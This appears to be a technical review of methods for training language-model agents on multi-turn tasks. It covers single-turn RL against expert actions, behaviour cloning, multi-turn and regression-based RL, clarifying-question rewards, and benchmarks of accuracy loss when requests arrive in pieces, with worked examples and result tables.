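They can still lead to different models, because a language model usually reasons before it acts. *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related method that gives partial reward for steps similar to the expert's. The model writes its own reasoning before each step, but only the step counts towards the reward. Training then reinforces whatever reasoning led to the right step, whereas cloning a full transcript would also teach the expert's wording. Since RL cannot reinforce an action the model never samples, Hu and colleagues clone the expert first and then apply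 RL.

Their theorem links agreement at single turns to success over the whole task. It concerns $P_t^\pi(s_t)$, the probability that policy $\pi$ finishes from state $s_t$ in the fewest possible turns, and it has four main assumptions:

- The environment is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result.
- There is exactly one shortest way to finish, and the expert takes it.
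- RL has converged, and in every training state the model now agrees with the expert at least as often as before.
- Every state that the model meets in use has a counterpart in the training data, with the same expert action and nearly the same behaviour by the model. "Nearly" means that the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of actions, is at most $\delta$.

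Under the first two assumptions, a single departure from the expert makes it impossible to finish in the fewest turns. With $r$ for the agreement reward, this gives

$$P_t^\pi(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)}\big[r(s_t,a)\,P_{t+1}^\pi(s_{t+1})\big]$$

Small gains at each turn compound into large ones over a run. A model that agrees with the expert 90 per cent of the time at each of ten turns completes the shortest path in 35 per cent of runs. At 97 per cent agreement, it does so in 74 per cent of runs.

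The theorem itself promises much less. For a shortest solution that ends at turn $T$, with $\pi_0$ the model before RL and $\pi^*$ the model after it,

$$P_t^{\pi^*}(s_t) \;\ge\; P_t^{\pi_0}(s_t) - 4\delta\,(T-t)$$

The proof loses up to $2\delta$ when it moves from a state in use to its counterpart in training. It does this once for each of the two models, so the loss can reach $4\delta$ per turn. The theorem limits how much harm training can do but does not establish any improvement. For a task of 23 turns with $\delta = 0.01$, the permitted loss is 0.92, which rules out almost nothing. The theorem also ignores runs that take a detour and then succeed.

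The experiments are more encouraging. Hu and colleagues used Robotouille, a simulated kitchen in which an agent cooks a dish by moving between stations. The expert was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the student was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. For each recipe, they collected about 100 successful expert runs and kept those with the fewest steps. They tested every model on ten new kitchen layouts, in three trials.

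| Success rate (%) | Burger (up to 10 steps) | Cheeseburger (up to 15) | Double cheeseburger (up to 23) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B expert | 53 | 73 | 20 |
| 7B model, prompted only | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 14B model, prompted only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 1.5B model, cloning | 30 | 57 | 13 |
| 1.5B model, cloning and single-turn RL | 73 | 70 | 30 |

The 14B model had no training on the task, so the small model's win over it, which the paper stresses, is less informative than the comparison with cloning, in which single-turn RL added 43, 13 and 17 points. Each figure appears to rest on 30 runs, so one run changes it by about three points. The study has no multi-turn RL baseline, so it doesn't show how much reducing the problem to single turns hurt performance.

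Skills carried over from long recipes to short ones, but not from short ones to long ones. The model trained on double cheeseburgers also made 50 per cent of the burgers and 37 per cent of the cheeseburgers, while the model trained on burgers failed at every other recipe.

### Limits that come from the expert

The student beat its expert on two of the three recipes, even though it was rewarded for agreeing with that expert. This is probably because its training data was filtered. The expert, a 70B model, failed in 47 per cent of its attempts to make a burger, but the student trained only on runs that succeeded in the fewest steps. The reward could teach the student to match the expert's best runs, but not to improve on them.

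If the expert's record contains a mistake, the reward counts the mistake as correct and a better action as wrong. Hu and colleagues tested this by replacing the expert's action with a worse one in some states, while keeping the runs successful. With 10, 30 and 50 per cent of the states altered, the success rate on burger tasks fell from 73 per cent to 67, 56 and 50 per cent. They describe the method as robust to noise, and the decline is gradual, but altering half the states still lowered the success rate by 23 percentage points.

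Exact matching also penalizes good actions that differ from the recorded one. *PivotRL* (2026), a study from NVIDIA, measured the effect on τ²-Bench, a test of conversational agents that use tools. All runs started from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and used the same expert trajectories. Cloning raised the model's score from 44.4 to 58.4, while single-turn RL with an exact-match reward reached only 57.3. Rewarding any action that a checker judged equivalent to the expert's brought the RL score to 59.7.

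In a random sample of turns, 71 per cent produced no learning signal because the model's attempts all succeeded or all failed. Training only on difficult turns with mixed results raised the score further, to 63.8. Among other tasks, the same method scored higher than cloning in terminal use (20.0 against 13.8) and web browsing (11.3 against 1.5), but lower in software repair (32.7 against 37.4).

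The better argument for PivotRL may be that the model keeps its other skills. On eight benchmarks unrelated to the training, cloning lowered the average score by 9.8 points, while PivotRL left it almost unchanged. In the worst case, cloning on terminal tasks lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition from 86.0 to 21.6. On software repair, PivotRL also matched the accuracy of RL on whole runs while generating about a quarter as many turns.

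Even a more lenient checker rewards the model for following the expert's plan. Suppose the expert looks up a customer's order before asking what is wrong. The checker can accept a differently worded lookup, but it will probably reject asking first, even if that solves the problem sooner. The prompts also come from the expert's runs, so the model never practises recovering from its own mistakes.

### Tasks in which earlier turns hardly matter

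When a program can score a turn on its own merits, single-turn RL can do without the expert. This works best if a bad turn does little damage to the turns after it. Jain, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards*, make this argument for programming exercises. At each turn the model writes a complete program, sees the result of some tests and may try again. However bad the last program was, the next one can be perfect. They call such a task one-step recoverable. For the best possible policy, the advantage of an action is then

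$$A^*(s,a) = R(s,a) - \max_{a'} R(s,a')$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, between 0 and 1. A mistake costs at most one turn's reward, which is the recoverability parameter $\mu$ from the analysis of DAgger with $\mu = 1$. Choosing the action with the highest immediate reward is also the best choice for the whole task. On Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, their method beat filtered behaviour cloning in three of four comparisons when the model wrote one program per turn.

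*COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies RL to the same idea. A reference model produces runs of up to three turns. The team keeps runs with at least one correct program, cuts them at each turn, and trains the model to write just the next program. The reward is the share of hidden tests that program passes. Training raised Qwen3 8B's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, from 32.3 to 38.5 per cent at the eighth turn, although it had covered only three turns.

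After three rounds of revision, the model scored 34.9 per cent, compared with 30.5 and 33.1 for two versions of multi-turn RL on the same base model. Chen and colleagues warn that the training data and settings differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that this task needs multi-turn RL.

Because the reward came from tests, the trained model could also do better than the runs it learned from. When both models were given the same 572 partial runs, the reference model's next programs had a hidden-test pass rate of 12.9 per cent, compared with 25.1 per cent for the trained model's. The remaining weakness is that the prompts reflect the reference model's habits. Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting loss in performance is at most of order $T\sqrt{\eta}$, where $T$ is the number of turns and $\eta$ limits how far the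 trained model may drift from the reference model, measured by KL divergence. They also note that the model cannot recover from some states in one step, for instance when it has misunderstood the problem. Similarly, an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email may be unable to undo the action in one step.

Earlier turns may also matter little in mathematics problems with simple feedback, though two studies disagree about this. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, found that single-turn RL makes models repeat themselves. When their single-turn model failed a problem five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer every time in about 70 per cent of cases. Multi-turn RL, with only a request to try again after each wrong answer, improved multi-turn success by up to 14 per cent.

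A team at Tencent came to the opposite conclusion. Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*, object that the earlier study gave its multi-turn model feedback between attempts but tested the single-turn model on independent attempts. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and tested every model in both ways on 1,319 problems. In the multi-turn versions, a wrong answer brought a fixed message telling the model to reflect and try again. The team tried three ways of assigning the reward:

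- Every response in a run that ended correctly earned 1.
- Only the final response counted in training, with the same reward.
- Every response counted, but the reward shrank with the number of turns $t$, as $1/\log_2(t+1)$. Success on the first turn earned 1, on the second 0.63 and on the third 0.5.

With up to eight turns and feedback, the single-turn and multi-turn models did about equally well. With eight independent attempts, the multi-turn models trained under the first two schemes did clearly worse than the single-turn models. The shrinking reward, which encourages a correct answer straight away, narrowed the gap.

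The team tested at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Eight independent attempts should then produce the same answer, so the test in effect measures accuracy on the first try. The single-turn model scored about the same on this test as it did with eight turns of feedback, which suggests that it gained little from revising. That fits the repetition the earlier study reported. The multi-turn models were worse at first and caught up through retries, so learning to revise seems to have made their first answers less accurate. For arithmetic, most users would rather have the right answer at once, and single-turn training did better on that measure.

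Liu, Song and colleagues explain their result by how little information the feedback gives. Telling the model that its answer is wrong rules out one number but doesn't help with the calculation. They call a task "complete information" if the earlier turns add almost nothing beyond this, and argue that most multi-turn inference is of this kind. That seems too broad for agents, because a search result or a customer's reply usually contains facts that the model could not have worked out alone.

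### Learning the parts before the whole

Single-turn RL can also prepare a model for multi-turn work. Yang and colleagues at the Chinese company Moonshot AI divided software repair into a fixed sequence of single-turn problems, an approach known as "Agentless". The model finds the relevant file, writes a fix and writes a test that reproduces the bug. They started from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, trained it further on about 150 billion tokens of programming data, and fine-tuned it on reasoning examples from DeepSeek R1. Finally, they used RL to train the model only on writing fixes and tests. A fix earned a reward of 1 if it passed the project's tests, and a test earned 1 if it failed on the faulty code and passed once the bug was fixed.

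The resulting model, Kimi-Dev, resolved 60.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified by writing 40 fixes and 40 tests per issue and choosing the fix that did best in the tests. With one of each, it resolved 48.0 per cent. The team then fine-tuned it on 5,016 trajectories in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked as an agent that chose its own steps. After this fine-tuning, Kimi-Dev resolved 48.6 per cent in a single attempt as a multi-turn agent.

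To test whether the single-turn skills had helped, Yang and colleagues took the model from each stage of training and fine-tuned it on the same agent trajectories. The version that had been through RL needed about 100 trajectories to match the original Qwen model trained on all 5,016. It also kept solving more issues beyond 70 turns, whereas the original model levelled off at around 50. Over three runs of the benchmark, the agent's first complete fix, written before it had seen any test results, solved 484 issues with the original model and 605 with the RL version.

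However, much of this gain came before RL. With 200 or more agent trajectories, the version given only the extra programming data did about as well as the version that also went through RL. The final multi-turn stage also used only cloning. Kimi-Dev is therefore good evidence that skills learned in single turns transfer to long tasks, but weaker evidence for single-turn RL.

### A test without these advantages

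In the kitchen, a good next step is known; in programming exercises and arithmetic, an earlier turn has little effect on the next; and in software repair, the parts can be practised separately. These conditions hold much less in negotiation, where there may be no expert to copy, the other side's replies reveal what it wants, and a concession is hard to take back.

Jiang and colleagues compared two uses of single-turn GRPO on six negotiation games, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct playing both sides. The short-sighted version treated each turn as an independent problem and ignored later rewards. The far-sighted version scored each message with an estimate of $Q^\pi$ fitted to the outcomes of earlier conversations. Averaged over the six games, the expected discounted reward in new scenarios rose from 0.47 before training to 0.56 with the short-sighted version and 0.62 with the far-sighted one.

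Short-sighted training thus achieved about three-fifths of the gain. When the two sides negotiated only the price of a second-hand item, the two versions scored nearly the same, at 0.54 and 0.55. In two other games, the sides had to divide several kinds of items, which they valued differently. The far-sighted version scored 0.70 against 0.58 in one of these games, but the two versions scored about the same in the other.

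## The case for optimising the whole interaction

Some of the most useful things a negotiator can do, such as finding out what the other side wants, bring no immediate reward. That may be why far-sighted training did better in the negotiation games. Many other tasks also involve useful actions that are rewarded only later. When Zhou and colleagues introduced ArCHer, they gave the examples of asking about a traveller's preferences before planning a trip and reading the manual before running a command.

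The case for multi-turn RL rests on such actions. It has four steps:

1. Some actions pay off only on a later turn, because all they do is give the model information.
2. A reward for the single response ranks such an action below an attempt at the answer. An attempt sometimes succeeds at once, and a question never does.
3. An expert who already has the information has no reason to look for it, so the demonstrations may never show the action.
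4. Neither single-turn RL nor behaviour cloning therefore teaches it. A reward for the whole interaction can, because the later success counts towards the earlier question.

Steps 2 and 3 have exceptions. A human judge may give a good question a high mark, and an expert who knows no more than the model will also have to ask. The argument applies when the reward checks for a finished answer and the expert has information the model lacks.

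### A support agent that can ask or guess

Suppose that a customer reports a fault to a support agent. The customer has device A or device B, with equal probability, and each device needs a different fix. The right fix works 95 per cent of the time and the wrong one 5 per cent. A fix that works earns 1. The agent can apply a fix straight away, or it can first ask which device the customer has, which costs 0.05. The expected returns are

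$$\text{guess: } \tfrac12(0.95)+\tfrac12(0.05)=0.50 \qquad\qquad \text{ask, then use the answer: } 0.95-0.05=0.90$$

Asking would remain the better choice at any cost below 0.45.

Single-turn RL optimises only the immediate reward. A guess earns 0.50 on average and a question earns −0.05, so training makes questions rarer until the agent always guesses.

Now suppose the company trains the agent on recordings of a human expert who sees the device on a screen. The expert never asks a question, applies the right fix and succeeds 95 per cent of the time. The model receives only the text of the conversation, in which identical complaints lead to fix A half the time and fix B the other half. The clone with the lowest loss therefore gives each fix a probability of one half, and it succeeds 50 per cent of the time however many recordings it is trained on.

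This does not contradict the horizon-free bound for behaviour cloning, which assumes that the expert's policy is among the candidates. No policy that cannot see the screen can copy this expert. Consulting the expert on the clone's own states, as DAgger does, would not add the question either, because the expert would still just name the right fix. (Giving the model the contents of the screen would solve the problem at once, and in practice a developer should try that first.)

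The company also has 1,000 logs from an older, mediocre agent that could not see the screen.

| What the old agent did | Runs | Successes | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed | 800 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Asked, then gave the right fix | 100 | 95 | 0.90 |
| Asked, then gave the wrong fix | 100 | 5 | 0.00 |

The 200 runs with a question have an average return of 0.45, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The average is lower because the old agent ignored half the answers on the next turn. A method that rates a question by the average return that followed it would therefore wrongly rate asking below guessing.

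A value function that assumes the best next action avoids this error. Let $s'$ be the situation after the customer has named the device. The logs show that the right fix is worth 0.95 there and the wrong one 0.05, so

$$Q(s,\text{ask}) = -0.05+\max_{a'}Q(s',a') = -0.05+\max(0.95,\;0.05)=0.90$$

An agent that follows these values always asks and always uses the answer, although the old agent did both in only a tenth of its runs.

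Filtered behaviour cloning gets only part of the way. Of the 500 successful runs, 100 contain a question, so the new agent asks 20 per cent of the time, exactly as often as the old one. It does learn to use the answer, since 95 of those 100 runs did so. Its success rate is

$$0.8\times0.50+0.2\,(0.95\times0.95+0.05\times0.05)=0.581$$

or 58.1 per cent. A stricter filter could make things worse. A lucky guess returns 1 and a success after a question returns 0.95, so keeping only the runs with the highest return would remove every question from the data.

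Repeating the procedure helps, though it then becomes a slow form of multi-turn RL. If the company runs the new agent, filters its runs and trains again, the share of conversations with a question rises to 31 per cent. Another round raises it to 46 per cent.

Standard multi-turn RL can also go wrong here. If the agent uses the answer with probability $q$, asking a question returns $0.9q$ on average, which beats guessing only when $q$ is above about 0.56. The old agent's $q$ was 0.5, so an on-policy method that starts from this agent will at first make questions rarer, even as it teaches the agent to use the answers. For the agent to learn to ask, it must get better at using answers before it stops asking altogether.

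### Training on conversations the model would have

Single-turn preference training has another weakness in dialogue. Its prompts are recorded dialogues, which usually contain an older model's replies. In use, the trained model writes those earlier replies itself, so it faces different histories from the ones it trained on. *Regressing the Relative Future* calls this mismatch covariate shift and likens it to the problem Ross and colleagues described for imitation learning.

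Its remedy, a method named REFUEL, changes both the histories and the reward:

1. The current model talks to a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. At that turn it writes two alternative responses, $y$ and $y'$.
3. It continues both conversations to the end, and a reward model scores each of them as a whole.
4. Training adjusts the probabilities of $y$ and $y'$ according to the difference between the two scores.

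The adjustment follows from a standard result. Suppose that the next policy should maximise $Q$ while paying a penalty for its KL divergence from the current policy $\pi_t$, with weight $1/\eta$. The ideal next policy is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)=\frac{\pi_t(y \mid s)\,e^{\eta Q(s,y)}}{Z(s)}$$

where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing $Z(s)$ would require a sum over every possible response. Taking logarithms and subtracting the equation for $y'$ from the one for $y$ removes it:

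$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s)}{\pi_t(y \mid s)}-\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y' \mid s)}{\pi_t(y' \mid s)}\right)=Q(s,y)-Q(s,y')$$

The right-hand side is unknown, but on average it equals the difference between the two conversation scores. REFUEL therefore fits the left-hand side to that difference by least squares, without a separate value network. For example, if $\eta=1$ and the conversation after $y$ scored 0.4 higher, training pushes $y$ towards becoming about 1.5 times as likely relative to $y'$ as it was before.

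The 2024 experiments trained Llama-3-8B-it, and Llama-3.1-70B-it simulated the user for up to five turns. GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with those of the original 8B model. An older method, REBEL, uses the same kind of regression, so versions of it can separate the effect of the conversation histories from the effect of optimising for later turns.

| Win rate (%) against the untrained 8B model | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 | Average |
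|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REBEL, old histories, last turn only | 60.0 | 51.2 | 51.6 | 46.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL, own histories, last turn only | 55.2 | 51.6 | 54.2 | 52.4 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| REBEL, old histories, future reward at any turn | 58.3 | 53.2 | 53.8 | 51.0 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| REFUEL, own histories, future reward at any turn | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-it, no further training | 70.4 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 61.2 |

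Either change alone adds about 2.7 points to the average, and the two together add about 5. REFUEL does worse than the short-sighted version on the first turn and better on every later turn. With 500 test conversations, each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the trend across turns is better evidence than any single comparison. The 8B model beats the 70B model on turns 4 and 5, though the larger model has the higher average.

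Another test took the user's questions from the UltraInteract dataset, so they did not depend on the model's replies. REFUEL won 79.6 per cent of comparisons, against 73.4 per cent for REBEL trained on the last turn with its own histories. The model could not draw information out of the user in this test, so REFUEL's advantage must have another source. Perhaps the model builds better on its own earlier answers. With old histories, REBEL won 70.4 per cent when trained on the last turn alone, but 34.4 per cent when trained on future rewards. Using future rewards can evidently do harm when the histories are wrong.

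REFUEL also has a guarantee, but only relative to policies whose behaviour the training data cover. The error bound includes, under a square root, the largest ratio between a better policy's probability of giving a response and the current model's probability of giving the same response. If the better policy always asks a question that the current model asks once in a hundred conversations, this ratio is at least 100. If the current model never asks it, the ratio is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error.

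### Rating a question by what follows

REFUEL's tests did not single out the gathering of information. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, studied it directly, with users who start from a vague request. They score a response $m_j$ on turn $j$ by the conversations that could follow it:

$$\mathrm{MR}(m_j)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{whole conversation} \mid g)\big]$$

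Here $g$ is the user's goal, and $R^*$ combines task success, a penalty for long conversations and a language model's rating of how engaging the exchange was. This "multiturn-aware reward" is essentially the Q-value of the response. The estimate comes from continuing the conversation for a few turns, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user.

One example from the paper closely resembles the support agent example. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words, without saying how to treat capitals or common words. The model can either write the function at once, guessing these details, or ask about them first. A helpfulness judge prefers the immediate answer. A correctness check gives both responses zero, because the code is wrong and the question contains no code. When the reward takes into account the next two or three turns, the question scores much higher.

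Wu and colleagues used this reward to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. In one version, the model imitated conversations built from the highest-scoring responses. Another version used online DPO, which applies DPO to new responses that the model generates during training.

| | Document editing (BLEU) | Programs that pass the tests (%) | Correct maths answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3 | 11.0 |
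| Original model, prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| Imitation of high-scoring conversations | 35.2 | 11.7 | 13.5 |
| Online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0 | 16.5 |

BLEU measures how much a text overlaps with a reference text. The paper reports an average relative improvement of 18.5 per cent over the prompted model. The absolute gains of 1.8, 2.0 and 4.0 points are modest, but the ordering of the methods supports the argument, since imitating good conversations barely beat prompting and training on fresh conversations did better. On the document task, the team also found that rewards looking one to three turns ahead beat every immediate reward they tried, including one with the same components as $R^*$.

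The evidence from real people is stronger. Wu and colleagues had 201 participants write a document with an anonymous assistant over at least eight turns. The trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent compared with the original model. Participants took longer with the prompted model than with either of the others, and one complained that it kept asking the same questions.

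The trained model also sometimes asked for clarification when it didn't need to. The team tested it, without further training, on Abg-CoQA, a set of questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. It asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous questions, up from 16 per cent for the original model, but it answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent. Learning when a question is worth asking is harder than learning to ask. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) also rates a question by the answer it leads to, but breaks ties in favour of answering directly, so that the model does not learn to ask when asking would not improve the answer.

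### When the request arrives in pieces

Models also make the opposite mistake of answering before they have the facts. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 600 ordinary test instructions, each split into pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before the boy is ready, then supplies one more fact per turn. The model can attempt an answer on every turn, and the conversation ends as soon as it answers correctly.

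Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39 per cent when the original instructions were split across several messages. GPT-4.1's score fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on programming and from 91.7 to 70.7 on arithmetic. When the models received all the pieces as a list in a single message, they kept 95 per cent of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Performance suffered even when an instruction was split into only two pieces.

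The models could still solve the tasks, but less reliably. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th). The score of the good runs fell by only 16 per cent, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. In many of the bad runs, the model filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed a full solution too early and kept it even after the user had supplied the facts. Reasoning models did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

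Reminders recovered part of the loss. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once and 59.1 when it received the instruction in pieces. Repeating all earlier pieces on every turn raised the lower score to 65.3. Restating the full instruction at the end instead raised it to 76.6, but a real user would have to know which message was the last.

This failure differs from the support agent's in that the simulated user reveals the missing facts whether or not the model asks, so the model only has to wait and then use them. The equivalent mistake for the support agent would be to guess that the customer had device A, hear that it was device B, and keep working on device A. The study also compares finished models rather than training methods, so it cannot establish that single-turn training caused the failure.

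In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied multi-turn RL to instructions split across turns, starting with complete questions and splitting them into more pieces as the model improved. The benchmark score rose from 62.6 to 75.1 per cent. They argue that rewarding only final accuracy, even over a whole conversation, would still encourage the model to guess on every turn, because abstaining earns nothing. They therefore withheld some of the facts in some training conversations and rewarded the model for declining to answer. The rate of correct abstention rose from 33.5 to 73.4 per cent.

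Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) closed much of the gap between single-turn and multi-turn performance without a reward for the trajectory. Their method, in *Found in Conversation*, relies on the same model doing well when it receives the whole task at once. They first fine-tune the model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing details. One copy then receives the complete task in a single message, while another receives it over several turns and writes its own intermediate replies. Training moves the second copy's token probabilities for the final answer towards those of the first. On arithmetic, models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 per cent of their single-turn performance.

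This result weakens the fourth step of the argument. Demonstrations written from the model's point of view, with the same facts missing, can teach it to wait and ask questions. But the method needs a complete version of each task, which a developer has when splitting up existing problems but usually cannot get from a real customer. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also rejects a lack of ability as the cause and attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean.

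### Where newer models stand

Newer models still lose accuracy when a request arrives in pieces. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward and found a loss of 33 per cent, down from 39. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python tasks.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) made the conversations harder in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*. Their simulated user reveals facts gradually, changes some of them and switches to a related task, with six such changes in a conversation. GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0 to 80.5 per cent on arithmetic, from 65 to 57 on web research and from 86 to 80 on software repair. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only two points on software repair, but the older GPT 5.1 fell from 72 per cent to zero, apparently because it used up its allowance of 100 tool calls per turn,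 mostly on looking through the code.

*ToolTurns* (2026) found that in tool-using dialogues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on opening requests and 68.6 per cent on second follow-ups. Part of that drop may come from the grading, because the judge did not see tool results from earlier in the conversation.

The largest recent losses appear in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), which adapted 414 of the original split tasks. The average score over eight models fell from 91.7 per cent when each task was given in a single message to 55.4 per cent when it was given in pieces. Unlike Laban and colleagues, Chen, Chen and colleagues scored only the final response, so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

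| Accuracy (%), single message → pieces | Programming | Arithmetic | Databases | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |

In the database column, five of the eight models, including two much smaller ones, score between 42 and 43 per cent, which suggests that something in the test limits the score. The losses in arithmetic are easier to trust, and they grow when the user proposes a different number and then withdraws it. In that case, GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell further, from 77 to 62 per cent. Across all the tasks, about 60 per cent of the new errors after a withdrawn proposal contained the rejected content.

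Programming is the exception, at least while the request stays the same. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score did not drop when the task came in pieces, but it fell to 44 per cent when the user changed the required name of a function. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 85 per cent in every version. The team suggests that recent progress in conversational and agentic coding may explain this robustness. That would fit the case for multi-turn training, but the study did not compare training methods, and the same models' results on tool calls show that they are not as robust on every kind of task.

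## When copying an expert breaks down on long tasks

Foster, Block and Misra proved that behaviour cloning need not get worse as tasks get longer, and that querying the expert further cannot improve on it in general. Yet developers keep finding that a model learns more from an expert when the model acts and the expert gives feedback on its actions. The usual way to do this with language models is on-policy distillation. The student model writes a response or a whole trajectory, a teacher model computes how likely it would have been to write each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Like behaviour cloning, this is imitation without a reward, but the student trains on situations that result from its own choices.

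*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters taught a student with 270 million. The teacher solves 59.9 per cent of the GSM8K arithmetic problems, while the student solved 9.1 per cent before training. The best versions of on-policy distillation raised the student's score to roughly 40 per cent, and every version clearly beat cloning on the same training problems.

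The theorem is correct, so such results must come from tasks that break its conditions or are easier than its worst case. Researchers have offered three main explanations: the learner cannot see or represent what the expert uses, the expert makes mistakes, or the learner never finds out the consequences of its own mistakes.

### Long tasks that a clone can manage

Cloning can work well on long agent tasks when the training data match the test. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) built workflows of 4, 8 or 16 table operations, such as filtering rows and then sorting them. At each step, the agent sees the tables made so far and two candidate operations, then chooses one and writes the tool call. The team trained Qwen models of several sizes to copy correct runs.

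| Workflows completed, out of 20 | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B model, trained on the same length | 20 | 20 | 17 |
| 8B model, trained on the same length | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1.7B model, trained on 4 steps only | 20 | 5 | 0 |

Compounding error cannot fully explain the result in the last row. In a separate test on 16-step workflows, the evaluators restored the correct state before every decision, so no mistake could carry over. The model trained on four steps still chose correctly only 50 per cent of the time after the fourth step. It could not handle these later states, which contain more tables than any it had trained on.

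This can happen even when the task length stays the same. Nie and colleagues trained another set of models on 16-step workflows in which only the tables needed for the next step were visible. In each of three training runs, the models completed all 50 new workflows when only those tables were visible and none when all the tables were visible. The theorem requires training data that represent the states the model will encounter, and for a language model that includes how the program displays them.

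Mistakes in this environment are also unusually harmless, because the tools reject a wrong call and leave the tables unchanged. An 8B model trained only on correct runs, with all the tables visible, still finished all 50 workflows after the evaluators forced it to make one rejected call.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

The theorem applies only when the learner can represent the expert's policy. The learner can't do this if it lacks information the expert uses or is too small, a problem researchers call misspecification.

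Misspecification can make the learner's error depend on the horizon again, because it puts a lower limit on the error rate per step. In the case the theorem covers, that rate keeps falling as data accumulate. Suppose instead that at each step the learner has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to tell which situation it is in and so taking the wrong action, and that more demonstrations will not lower that chance. The probability of at least one departure from the expert is then $1-0.99^H$, which is 39 per cent over 50 steps and 99 per cent over 450.

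In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in three simulated locomotion tasks: making a two-legged walker run, a dog walk, and a humanoid walk. The expert learned by RL with access to the exact state of the simulated body. The learner saw only the three most recent observations and imitated the expert by cloning or by DAgger, in which the expert labels the states the learner reaches.

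Song and colleagues varied episode length from 50 to 450 steps and measured how far each learner fell short of the expert, as a share of the available reward. Cloning's shortfall grew strongly with episode length, and DAgger's less so. Foster, Block and Misra had found little dependence on episode length in similar tasks where the learner could represent the expert's policy. Song's team therefore suggests that misspecification, meaning the learner's inability to represent that policy, may be a more fundamental reason than too few demonstrations for why cloning gets worse with length.

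This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, because the two studies compared also differ in other ways. The actions were also continuous, unlike a language model's tokens. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* describes the horizon-free analysis as ill-suited to continuous control and cites a proof that changing the learning procedure cannot prevent errors from compounding exponentially in that setting.

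How much the missing information matters depends on how predictable the environment is. In the mathematical model that Song and colleagues analyse, each observation has a probability $\delta$ of being misleading. If each action always has the same result, a learner that uses its whole history can work out the state from its first few observations and keep track of it afterwards. Its loss in fidelity can then stay within order $\delta$ however long the task is. If the state instead changes at random at every step, old observations don't help the learner identify the current state, so a longer memory does not reduce the loss. Over $H$ steps, that loss is at least of order $\delta H$, up to its maximum.

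The experiments fit this account. With deterministic dynamics, DAgger did best on all three tasks and took less computing time than RL. Adding random noise to the motors in the humanoid and dog tasks helped RL gain on DAgger, and RL did better at the higher noise levels. RL can look for the best behaviour possible with what the learner sees, which may differ from anything the expert does, because it does not have to reproduce decisions that depend on hidden information.

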